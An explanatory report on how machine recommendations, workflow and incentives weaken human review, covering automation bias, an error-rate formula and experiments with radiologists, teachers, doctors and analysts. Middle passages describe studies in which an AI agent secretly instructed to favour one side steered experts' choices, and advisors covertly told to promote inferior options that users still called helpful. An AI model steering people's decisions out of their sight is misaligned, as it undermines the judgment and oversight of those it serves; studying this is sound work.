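# Human-in-the-loop bias: how machine recommendations, workflow and incentives distort human oversight

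## What is human-in-the-loop bias, and how does it differ from a biased model?

Human-in-the-loop bias is systematic error in decisions that a machine recommends and a person approves. It comes from how the recommendation, workflow and incentives influence the reviewer, so it can appear even when the machine is fairly accurate. Hospitals, lenders, employers and police forces all have people review machine recommendations, and they usually expect the reviewer to catch the machine's mistakes.

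In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), an algorithm that sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that officers frequently followed the tool anyway, and calls this a classic case of people deferring to a machine. But frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of deference, because an officer who checks every file carefully will also often agree with a tool that is often right. Better evidence would come from the cases where HART was wrong, and most of the field's vocabulary describes what reviewers do in such cases.

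### The vocabulary

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, change or reject a machine's output before it takes effect. The Durham officers are an example. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and steps in only when something looks wrong. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, gives industrial robotics as an example of this arrangement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

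These labels describe only a person's position in the process, though it is easy to read more into them. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price define "human in the loop" and then warn that the definition is misleading. They want policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine, because adding a person creates problems of its own.

Model bias is systematic error in the machine's output. Anyone who has cases with known answers can measure it before a reviewer sees the output. If HART had rated one group of suspects too high, that would have been model bias, regardless of how officers used the ratings.

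An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the recommendation. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation shows over-reliance, and one who rejects a right recommendation shows under-reliance. Psychologists often trace under-reliance to algorithm aversion, a distrust of algorithms that persists even after people see evidence that the algorithm does better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, places algorithm aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of a spectrum and describes automation bias as often the more dangerous. That may be true, but it depends on how often the machine is right. If it is right 95% of the time, a reviewer sees nineteen recommendations that could be wrongly rejected for every one that could be wrongly accepted.

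Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it more loosely as over-relying on an automated system, and note that in severe cases people favour the system's answer even when they can see evidence that contradicts it. It is often discussed alongside complacency and anchoring. Complacency is reduced vigilance, in which people using automation detect fewer malfunctions than they would if they did the job by hand. Anchoring is the influence of a number on the judgments a person makes after seeing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a model's score, and their decisions were no more accurate than without it.

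The term "complacency" calls for some caution. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out that researchers disagree about what it is and how to measure it, and that using the word blames the operator before anyone has looked at the tool. In their case study of radiologists reading mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas, the software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases. Complacency can't fully explain the harmful effects, because they could occur even among readers who said they mistrusted the software.

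### Where the idea came from

This worry predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described industrial process plants where engineers had automated normal operation and left operators to watch for trouble. The paper argued that skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching is out of practice when they have to step in. Attention fades too, and laboratory studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

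Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. The company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this task impossible, because if human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, the operator has no clear basis for choosing which of them to accept.

Not all of this applies to people who review separate cases, such as loan applications. A plant operator watches a continuous process that may go wrong in seconds, while a loan reviewer has a file for each application. The problem of competence applies to both, and it grows as machines improve.

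*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, even though their instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

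*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. This line of work gave the field its two standard categories of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it.

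According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the people without the computer did better. *Automation*, Skitka's final report for a research agreement with NASA, describes an experiment of the same design with 80 students. Each student handled 100 events, such as a gauge drifting into its red zone, over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each. One group had a monitoring aid that prompted them, and the experimenters told this group that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong instruction on six others.

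On the six events where the aid was silent, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On the six events where the aid gave a wrong instruction, aided students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet they scored higher over all 100 events, 88.67 against 83.68, because the aid helped them so much on the 88 events where it was right. The aid also produced a kind of mistake that students working alone hardly ever made, so evaluating it requires both the total score and the results on the twelve events where it failed.

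Asked after the same experiment how reliable the aid was, the students estimated about 81%, when the true figure was 94%. They had still made errors by following it, which fits badly with the idea that they simply had blind faith in the computer.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey published a review that treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention, with excessive trust in the machine behind both. As Jovchevski and colleagues summarise it, the bias tends to grow when the aid recommends a specific action rather than merely supporting the person's analysis, and it varies with workload, time limits and who is accountable for what. Parasuraman and Manzey could not tell from the studies available at the time whether people who follow a wrong instruction after seeing evidence against it have given that evidence less weight than the instruction,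 or have looked at it without taking it in.

### What is wrong with automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and engineers at Delft, base their account on that gap. They call automation bias weak when a person follows the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, and strong when the person has paid attention to that evidence and follows the machine anyway.

For the weak form, they cite a study of 120 final-year medical students using a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. For the strong form, they cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated percentages of tumour cells with and without AI help. In 67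 of 560 assisted estimates, an expert abandoned an independent assessment to follow a contradicting AI recommendation. The change improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct estimate wrong 38 times.

A sceptic could argue that the pathology result doesn't show bias, because it is sensible for an unsure expert to defer to a tool they know has a good record, even if doing so sometimes turns out badly. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the expert's confidence is irrelevant, because trust is well calibrated only when it matches what the system can actually do. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers. The officer thinks a gig worker applying for a loan is probably creditworthy, but defers to the system's high-risk label anyway. However unsure the officer felt, there was a specific reason to trust the system less in that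 case.

The loan officer example is convincing. The pathologist example is less so, because there were 29 good switches and 38 bad ones, and a slightly better tool would have reversed that balance. A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, is better evidence for the strong form. Players first judged from a partner's record how likely the partner was to cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those given advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

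The weak form of the wrong is negligence, where the reviewer had the means and the duty to check but didn't. The strong form is deference, where the reviewer treats the machine's judgment as more authoritative than their own simply because it comes from a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues object to deference on two grounds. The first is the reviewer's autonomy. A radiologist who sees an irregular nodule in a heavy smoker, concludes that it is probably not benign, and discharges the patient because the software said "benign" has acted against their own belief. The second is that a decision about someone's health or liberty calls for reasons drawn from that person's case. The system's general reliability is not such a reason, and the organisation could already rely on it before adding a reviewer.

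Deferring to a machine may be rational when it reliably and greatly outperforms people on something they cannot check. Human intervention may even be undesirable in such cases.

### Why a wider term is needed

Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the contrary evidence was accessible in practice. They exclude errors that arise because design or workload makes checking unreasonably demanding, as well as deference that an institution has made prudent. They cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers thought risk-assessment tools were not particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because doing so reduced the professional risk attached to their decisions. They also note that doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system used in prescribing, risk a reputation as overprescribers and even the loss of their licence.

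This is a reasonable way to divide blame. But a patient or a defendant is just as badly off whether the reviewer approved a wrong recommendation because they were overworked, were frightened or trusted the machine too readily, and an organisation that relies on review needs to know about all three causes.

"Human-in-the-loop bias" has no settled definition. This report uses it to mean systematic error in final decisions caused by how recommendations, workflow and incentives influence the reviewer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) uses a similar phrase more narrowly, for what happens when annotators, the people who label data for training AI, judge suggestions that an AI has already made. It focuses on automation bias and over-reliance.

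Seeing the machine's recommendation changes what the reviewer looks for and how much proof a different answer seems to need. The workflow determines when the reviewer sees the recommendation, how many cases are waiting and how long the reviewer can spend on each. Incentives determine the penalty for disagreeing, which may be extra paperwork, lost pay or blame if the machine was right.

Ordinary working conditions can undermine human oversight. In a small workshop described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) told participants that university examination rules required a human to check an AI's grading, then gave them 20 minutes to check 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating. With so little time, reviewers could be expected to miss some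 mistakes even if they didn't place too much trust in the AI.

### The arithmetic of review

A short formula separates the machine's contribution to the final errors from the reviewer's. Let p be the machine's error rate. Let q be the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects. Let r be the wrongful-override rate, the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer changes into errors. Then

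**final error rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r**

The term p(1 − q) covers the machine's errors that remain after review, and (1 − p)r covers errors that the reviewer introduces.

Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, giving 500 errors and 9,500 correct outputs. Two reviewers each add 95 errors by wrongly changing 1% of the correct outputs, but one catches 60% of the machine's errors and the other 10%.

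| | Machine alone | Reviewer who catches 60% | Reviewer who catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors left in place | 500 | 200 | 450 |
| Correct outputs turned into errors | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Final errors in 10,000 cases | 500 | 295 | 545 |

The organisation makes 295 errors with the more alert reviewer and 545 with the other. The second total is higher than if the machine had decided alone, because review helps only when it removes more errors than it adds. The machine is identical in both columns, so testing it would give a 5% error rate each time and could not show which reviewer the organisation had.

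For a batch of cases already reviewed and scored, the formula is simple arithmetic. It assumes that every output and every decision is either right or wrong, that someone can find out which, and that a reviewer who replaces one wrong answer with another has not caught an error. It also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up appointment.

Predicting how many errors will get past both a machine and its reviewer requires more than their separate error rates. If the machine errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer, working alone, errs in 10%, together they would let through 0.5% only if their failures were independent. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, explain why they often aren't. They studied computer-aided mammography, counted only missed cancers, and wrote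 the reader's failure rate in the form used here: the chance of failing when the machine succeeds, plus the chance of failing when it fails, each weighted by how often it happens. Cases that are hard for the software may also be hard for the reader, who is then least reliable where help is most needed. The software's output may also change how the reader interprets the mammogram.

One worked example uses invented but realistic figures. Nine in ten cancers are easy to spot and one is difficult. The software fails on 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones, and the reader using it misses 18.9% of cancers overall. If the software's failure rate on easy cancers fell to a tenth of its original level, the reader would still miss 18.7%. The same reduction on the much rarer difficult cancers would lower the figure to 17.1%. Improving the software on easy cancers makes little difference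 because the reader does nearly as well on them when the software fails as when it works.

Even if p fell to zero, the final error rate would be r, so in the two-reviewer example a flawless machine would still leave 100 errors in 10,000 cases. This assumes that the reviewer behaves as before. Strigini and colleagues doubt that this holds for large changes, since readers who sense that a machine has improved may pay it less attention. A catch rate measured with an older model may therefore not apply when the same people use a newer one.

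A low catch rate does not prove bias. The reviewer who catches 10% of the errors may lack the skill to spot the rest, and might have made the same mistakes working alone. To show that the review setup is at fault, an evaluator has to compare that reviewer's results with those of similar reviewers who judge the same cases without the recommendation, with more time, or with less to lose by disagreeing.

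## Why do reviewers accept a wrong recommendation when the evidence is in front of them?

A radiologist who reads a mammogram with the help of software sees the same image whether the software is right or wrong. In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how well this protects radiologists against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

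| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. With a machine that is wrong in 30% of cases, the formula for final errors gives an error rate of about 29% for the very experienced readers and about 38% for the inexperienced readers, compared with 30% if they had copied every suggestion.

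These numbers don't carry over to a real clinic. Dratsch and colleagues invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be, and no patient depended on the result. Correct suggestions may also have raised the scores in the middle column, so the drop probably overstates how much worse the readers did than they would have done alone. Still, experienced readers often followed wrong advice about an image they could see for themselves.

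The experiment cannot show whether these readers skipped the evidence (the weak form of automation bias) or looked at it and then doubted themselves (the strong form). When a recommendation comes with an argument, as those from chatbots usually do, a reviewer can also be persuaded by the argument. Asking reviewers to look at the evidence again will help those who skipped it, but will do little for those who looked at it and still accepted the recommendation.

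Reviewers may skip the evidence or doubt themselves because they treat the machine as an authority and give its recommendations extra weight. Experimenters can measure this effect by showing people the same recommendation attributed to different sources.

### When the machine's answer replaces the search

Sánchez also reports an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were incorrect, which suggests that bad prompts altered how they searched as well as how they interpreted what they saw. But the study is weak support for any general claim, because it had only ten readers and its test set was deliberately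 full of AI errors.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors a chance to discover that an AI was wrong. In their first experiment, 105 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients for a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw only this label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

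The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both, the difference between 70% and 20%. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other. So they overrated the drug for the patients they expected it to help a lot, but were about right for the others, even though the label had led them to expect little benefit there. Their treatment decisions were more harmful than their ratings, because the label led them to withhold an effective drug from many patients who would have benefited.

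In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The doctors' average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2, and they again treated many more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, 78% against 37%.

Following the label limited what the doctors could learn. To find out whether a drug works, a doctor has to see what happens to patients who don't get it. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to estimate how many would have recovered anyway. Because the doctors used the drug most on the patients they already expected it to help, accepting the label and neglecting the evidence reinforced each other.

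But a shortage of evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 11 of the patients labelled less sensitive and left about 19 untreated, and the treated patients were no more likely to recover. This gave the doctors a fair comparison, but they still rated the useless drug at 47 out of 100. Vinas and colleagues point to causal illusions, in which people overestimate a treatment because they often see it followed by recovery.

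It is unclear how much of this is due to AI, because no group of doctors saw patients without labels or with labels from a human colleague. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public in experiments that did not explicitly present the classification as an AI's, so any official-looking label might have had the same effect.

The doctors' behaviour is also more reasonable than it looks. Nobody told them whether the system had been validated, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. In practice, a doctor would also know each patient's history, which could expose a bad label sooner. The participants were survey-platform users who said they were doctors, and no real patient was at risk. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that feedback alone may not correct a wrong recommendation. An organisation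 cannot assume that its reviewers will learn a system's weaknesses from experience, even when they see the outcome of every case.

### When reviewers trust the machine over their own judgment

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested machine authority more directly in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A list beside the exercise stated which answers were correct, so finding the fair mark took almost no skill.

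Some teachers saw a list with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was too harsh. The rest saw a list with one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested mark was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues randomly assigned both the label and the direction of the error, then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark. The average was 1.59 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%.

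When the suggested mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.94 under the human label and 1.82 under the AI label, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 points narrower to 0.41 points wider, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A test on all the teachers together gives better evidence that direction matters, because the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

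The machine's special authority seems to account for only a small part of the problem here, so teachers' excessive trust in a colleague's harsh mark deserves as much attention as their excessive trust in an AI's. When the suggested mark was labelled as a colleague's, teachers finished 1.39 points from the fair mark, even though the answers had already been checked for them. The suggestion itself was 3 points off. When it was labelled as an AI's, they finished another 0.30 points away. Every teacher saw a suggested mark of 5, so the experiment can't show how much of the 1.39 points came from the suggestion and how much from teachers' usual marking habits.

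To explain the effect, Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers what they thought of the grader, then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through those opinions. For harsh marks, the grader's perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect of the AI label, and its perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each separately and the ratings overlap. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. The teachers gave their opinions after they had chosen a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

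The teachers rated the AI less favourably than the human colleague overall, and lower on ability in both scenarios, so it is odd that perceived ability should have made them keep its marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness looks like competence, which could explain why the AI's disadvantage in perceived ability was smaller when its mark was harsh. But it doesn't explain why teachers followed the harsh AI more closely than a colleague they rated higher.

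What people say about a machine may be a poor guide to whether they will follow it. The teachers' average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet they let its harsh marks stand more often than a colleague's. In the first of the drug experiments, doctors who considered the AI more reliable, or who had a more positive attitude to AI in general, did not follow its labels significantly more than the others.

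Other experiments give mixed results on whether people defer more to a machine than to a person. People seemed to do so in Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game, but in an experiment Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI or a human expert. This may be partly because the doctors had good reason to believe a human expert. The safest reading is that people rely on advice when they are unsure, and that labelling the advice as AI-generated increases this reliance in some tasks but not in others.

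### When the machine makes a good case

The Greek teachers saw only a number, whereas AI agents also give arguments for their choices as they carry out long tasks. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how such arguments affect specialists. The 50 participants were analysts with experience in causal inference, the estimation of cause and effect from data. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the company behind the study.

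The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend an advisory programme to all its farms or close it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity. This left the analysts with four choices before they could make a recommendation:

- They could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating cost.
- They could compare how farms changed over time, or compare farms directly and adjust for the differences between them.
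- They could estimate the effect on the farms that had enrolled or on the whole membership.
- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

A competent analyst could defend either option each time. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told it to make the strongest honest case for that option. The instructions prohibited falsifying data and let the agent change position if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flip.

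Experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to cover to 92% on how to measure productivity.

Because the agent's side was random, analysts who ignored it would have matched it half the time. That makes it possible to turn the 86% into a measure of influence. Suppose the agent settles a share d of the choices, and the analysts make the rest as they would have anyway. Then

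**agreement = d + (1 − d)/2**

and an agreement of 86% means that d is 72%. Herdağdelen and colleagues arrive at the same figure by comparing how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83.

This result shows deferral but not over-reliance, because neither option was wrong. The catch rate is meaningless here because there were no errors to catch. A colleague who checked the finished analysis would have found no mistake in any of the four choices.

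The choices still mattered because each could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%. The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker and not statistically significant. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closure. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier leanings alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst could therefore think hard about the final recommendation and still deliver a result largely determined by the coin an hour earlier.

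Going along with the agent may have been reasonable. When both options are sound, an analyst loses little by taking the one that comes with a good argument. The organisation loses more if it treats the analyst's signature as proof of independent judgment. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes a separate check in which an agent with no assigned leaning chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten analysts used that agent, they might all agree, but their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

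It is hard to tell how many of the analysts the agent persuaded. On 38 occasions an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. These analysts changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's alternatives on two of the choices in a single line. That analyst may have been persuaded, or may have wanted to get on with the job. In most cases the analyst had no view to change. The agent stated its position first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. In those cases the analysts seem to have relied on the agent to examine the evidence rather than been persuaded by its arguments.

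Afterwards the analysts had to explain each choice without rereading their conversations with the agent. 77% repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on every choice were about as confident in their conclusions (71 out of 100) as those who had departed from it at least once (73).

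The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it seems, because someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason for doing so and may not think to add who suggested it. Either way, an auditor who read only these explanations would have concluded that the agent barely mattered. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

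The trial has other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, so early results could have influenced it, though an effect of 72 points is too large for that to explain. They used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. They told the agent to argue for one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. No analyst worked with an agent that presented both sides, or with a human colleague who argued just as well for one. The trial therefore shows that a one-sided case from an agent can persuade specialists, but not whether they would have resisted the same case from a person.

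Another 11 analysts chose to work without the agent. Six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it, and they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65. The analysts were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may also have differed in skill or patience. But if the agent caused even part of the difference, an employer who counted only errors would see a clear improvement and miss that the agent was now making most of the judgment calls.

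The same kind of influence can lead people to choose a worse option over a better one. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 participants made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. Some participants consulted a neutral AI advisor, and others used one with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. The misaligned advisors raised the odds of preferring the inferior option roughly five to eight times, yet most participants who used them described them as helpful. The participants were not professional reviewers and were choosing for themselves in invented situations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an office or a hospital. Even so, it would be unwise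 to rely on a reviewer's sense that the advice was good.

### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Experience gave some protection in the mammography experiment. The very experienced readers caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but they still missed more than half. Experience ought to help a great deal in this task, because rating a mammogram depends heavily on having seen many others.

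The other experiments are less encouraging. Teaching experience did not significantly change how the Greek teachers responded to the AI label. The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. The effect was close to zero among teachers who were older, had only a first degree or were less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of these groups' confidence intervals overlap. Even so, the result does not support the idea that the staff who know most about technology are best at overseeing it.

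IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that in the Anthropic trial, none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference. It was also a hard test of expertise, because knowledge of statistics does not settle whether a cooperative should care more about yield per hectare or costs. An expert can recognise an invalid method, but has less of an advantage when both methods are valid.

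This may be why a study of a task where answers can be invalid is more encouraging. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying expertise in data science thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a hiring assessment from a major US company. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they completed less of the assessment.

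Twenty people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit. But the study fits with the others if expertise makes people able to check, even though they may not do so. The Greek teachers had the answer key in front of them, and many still failed to apply it. Knowing about AI doesn't guarantee that people will check either. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The experts in Iqbal's study did check, but an employer who measured only how much of the assessment each person finished would have rated them lower for it.

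## Does it matter when and where in the workflow the person sees the machine's answer?

The radiologists rating mammograms and the Greek teachers marking exercises saw a suggested answer before giving their own. People could instead judge the case first and see the recommendation afterwards. Two trials published in 2026 tried this with doctors, and judging first did not improve final decisions in either. The order does change how people use a machine's answer, but the result also depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing and on how much work it takes to disagree.

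### Six places to put a reviewer

A lender whose system recommends approving or refusing each loan could put its loan officer in any of six positions in the workflow. The step counts for accepting or overriding the recommendation are invented for illustration.

| Position | What the officer has seen | If the officer changes nothing | Steps to accept or override |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The recommendation, then the file | The recommendation stands | Accept: 1 (confirm). Override: 3 (change the outcome, give a reason, confirm) |
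| Both at once | The file with the recommendation beside it | The recommendation stands | Accept: 1. Override: 3 |
| AI-second | The file, then the recommendation after recording an answer | The officer's own answer stands | When they disagree, accept: 2 (change the answer, confirm). Override: 1 (confirm) |
| Second reader | The file and a first decision by the machine | The first decision stands | Accept: 1. Override: 3, or more to raise something the machine missed |
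| Exception handler | Only files that a rule picks out, such as those where the machine disagrees with a first officer | The first officer's decision stands | Accept: 3. Override: 1 |
| Final approver | A finished decision letter, often with a summary of the file | Nothing goes out | Accept: 1. Override: 4 (find the fault, return the letter, explain, review it again) |

In the AI-second position, an officer has to undo finished work to follow the machine but can override it with one click. Showing the recommendation later therefore changes which choice is easier as well as what the officer knows.

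The first two positions can be hard to tell apart, because someone with a recommendation beside a file may well read the recommendation first. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes a stricter kind of AI-first, in which the AI analyses the images and the radiologist then makes a diagnosis from the candidates it identified. The radiologist may never look at a lesion that the AI misses.

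Real defaults can be less obvious than those in the table. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Every finding on the form started at "no", with a likelihood of 0%. A radiologist could ignore an AI warning without touching the form, but had to change two entries to agree with it. The researchers did not vary these defaults, so their effect is unknown. A little extra effort can matter to busy people, though. One radiologist interviewed for *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* threatened to stop using an AI tool if it needed too many clicks.

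*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence about whether effort affects how often people override a first reading. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. They could confirm a mark, dismiss it or add a new one. They dismissed 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms (49%), but added only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed (38%). Dismissing a mark takes less work than searching for an unmarked cancer, which may explain some of the gap, but the missed cancers may also have been harder to see.

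When the first reading was wrong, the odds that these second readers corrected it were about twice as high for an AI reading as for a human one, so they were not especially deferential to the machine. They also corrected more errors when they knew who or what had done the first reading.

### The case for answering first

The argument for showing the AI's recommendation second is that people cannot anchor on a recommendation they have not yet seen. Fogliato and colleagues measured anchoring in radiologists using an AI that gave each finding a likelihood and displayed a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. Findings just below and just above that threshold are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in how often radiologists reported them shows the triangle's effect. The jump was 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's output together with the image, and 11 points among those who had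 to record a provisional diagnosis first.

The difference came mostly from less serious findings. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it almost equally often (67% and 65%).

Recording your own answer before seeing the machine's is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. The approach comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and diagnostic time-outs as examples from those fields.

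In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Three "forcing" designs made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or gave no AI help.

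When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. Forcing raised the catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that people replaced with the right ingredient, from 8% to 27%. That is a large improvement, but people with no AI got 49% of the same meals right. Over all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). Those averages imply that it lowered accuracy by roughly five points on the meals where the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting.

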